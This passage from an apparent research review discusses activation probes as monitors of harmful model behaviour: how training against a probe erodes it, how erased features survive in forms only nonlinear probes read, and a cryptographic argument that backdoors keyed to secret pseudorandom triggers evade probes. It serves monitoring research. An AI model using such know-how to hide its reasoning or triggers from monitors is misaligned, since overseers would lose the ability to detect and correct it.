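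Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and tracked the probe from before training. When training could lower the score directly by changing the activations, this original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used in training was updated. Its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the score served only as a reward for the text the model wrote, so how the score entered training mattered more than whether the probe was updated. The team ran each setting only once.

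In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it ranked harmful replies below harmless ones more often than not. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so recovering the signal did not require extra capacity. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as they added in a model trained without any penalty for harm.

The same researchers also found a direct counterexample to the idea that a probe keeps working after training only if the model uses the feature it reads. They trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell land birds from water birds, using photos in which the background always predicted the answer. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the model was right only 51.6% of the time. They then penalised the classifier for responding to the background's direction in the activations. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to at least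 93%, so the model had largely stopped using the background. With some versions of the penalty, the original probe for the background still had an AUROC near 1, but with others, even new nonlinear probes could no longer detect the background.

### A used feature that linear probes can't read

In the harm experiments, a new linear probe was enough, but Fel and colleagues also built a small artificial network in which it wasn't. The network predicts a label from several ordinary features and one unwanted feature. It can be right 80.6% of the time with the unwanted feature and at most 65.2% without it. At one layer, they erased everything a linear probe could use to read the unwanted feature, and they repeated the erasure as the network continued to train.

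With occasional erasure, the network rebuilt the unwanted feature along a new direction. A linear probe could read it, with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93, and another erasure lowered the network's accuracy to about 50%. With frequent erasure, the linear probe's R² was at most 0.014, but an MLP probe's was 0.99. Another erasure left accuracy at 80%, which the network couldn't have reached without the unwanted feature. So the network was using a feature that only the MLP probe could read.

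The toy example helps to show how this is possible. If a and b are each +1 or −1, then

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

because both sides equal 2 when a = b = 1 and 0 in the other three cases. Suppose that b is the unwanted feature and that erasure removes the plain b term. What remains is ½(1 + a + ab). If a and b are independent and each sign is equally likely, a linear probe for b has an AUROC of 0.5, because neither a nor ab is correlated with b. But a later layer can multiply ab by a and get b back, since a² = 1. In the trained network, the unwanted feature survived in roughly this form, as a product with the ordinary features.

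The network needs a nonlinear layer after the erasure to use the feature. In a version trained without one, an MLP probe still read the feature well, with an R² of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 50% because the network had no way to decode it. A nonlinear probe could therefore decode the feature in both networks, although only the first network used it.

This result comes from one run of a tiny network, but something similar happened in DINOv2. After the background was erased at a middle layer, new linear probes had an AUROC of 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers. If a developer suspects that a model encodes a feature in a way linear probes can't read, they can use a nonlinear probe at the same layer or try a linear probe at a later one.

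### Can expressive probes help in the worst case?

Haralambiev argues that nonlinear probes can't solve the problem in general. A nonlinear probe may be able to represent the rule that determines when a model misbehaves, but it still has to learn that rule from examples, and some rules are impossible to learn efficiently.

The theorem behind this argument concerns a model that misbehaves whenever a secret rule outputs 1, which happens for half of all inputs. The rule comes from a pseudorandom function. Such a function uses a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is a standard assumption in cryptography. The proof then works by contradiction:

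1. Suppose that an efficient algorithm predicts the rule on new inputs with a success rate noticeably above one half.
2. Run it on a model whose rule comes from an unknown function, which is either pseudorandom or truly random.
3. If the function is truly random, its outputs on new inputs are fresh coin flips, so the algorithm is right half the time. If the function is pseudorandom, the algorithm does better.
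4. Counting its correct predictions therefore reveals which kind of function it is, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

The proof covers every efficient algorithm, so an MLP that sees only the inputs does no better than a linear classifier. The argument is much weaker for probes on activations. Haralambiev reasons that a model computes its activations efficiently from the input, so a probe on them is also an efficient algorithm. But the model computes them with the secret key built into its weights. If it computes the rule's output before choosing a reply, that output may be in the activations, where even a linear probe could read it. The paper's appendix acknowledges this gap. The proof treats the model as a black box, and it is only a conjecture that a real network's weights would hide the rule.

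Even a perfectly hidden rule would have detectable effects. If a model is about to begin a hostile reply, the activation that produces the first word has to differ from one that produces a friendly word. A probe reading that activation only has to recognise the hostile reply, not learn the rule.

Ordinary harmful content is very different from such a rule. A pseudorandom function gives similar inputs unrelated labels, and no feasible number of examples would help a classifier predict the label of a new input. People can judge whether a request is harmful without a secret key, and the linear probes of Bakker and Louizos learned to detect unsafe exchanges well from only 600 prompts. Haralambiev's experiment also used a simple rule, whether a question is about weight, and a keyword search could find most such questions. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes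 such rules towards cryptographic complexity, but lists their complexity as an open question. The experiment used only difference-of-means probes, so it doesn't test the claim about nonlinear probes.

The theorem is more relevant to a backdoor deliberately built with a secret trigger. Poor generalisation also limits ordinary harm probes, but better training data can help, as it did for the Gemini attention probe on long texts.
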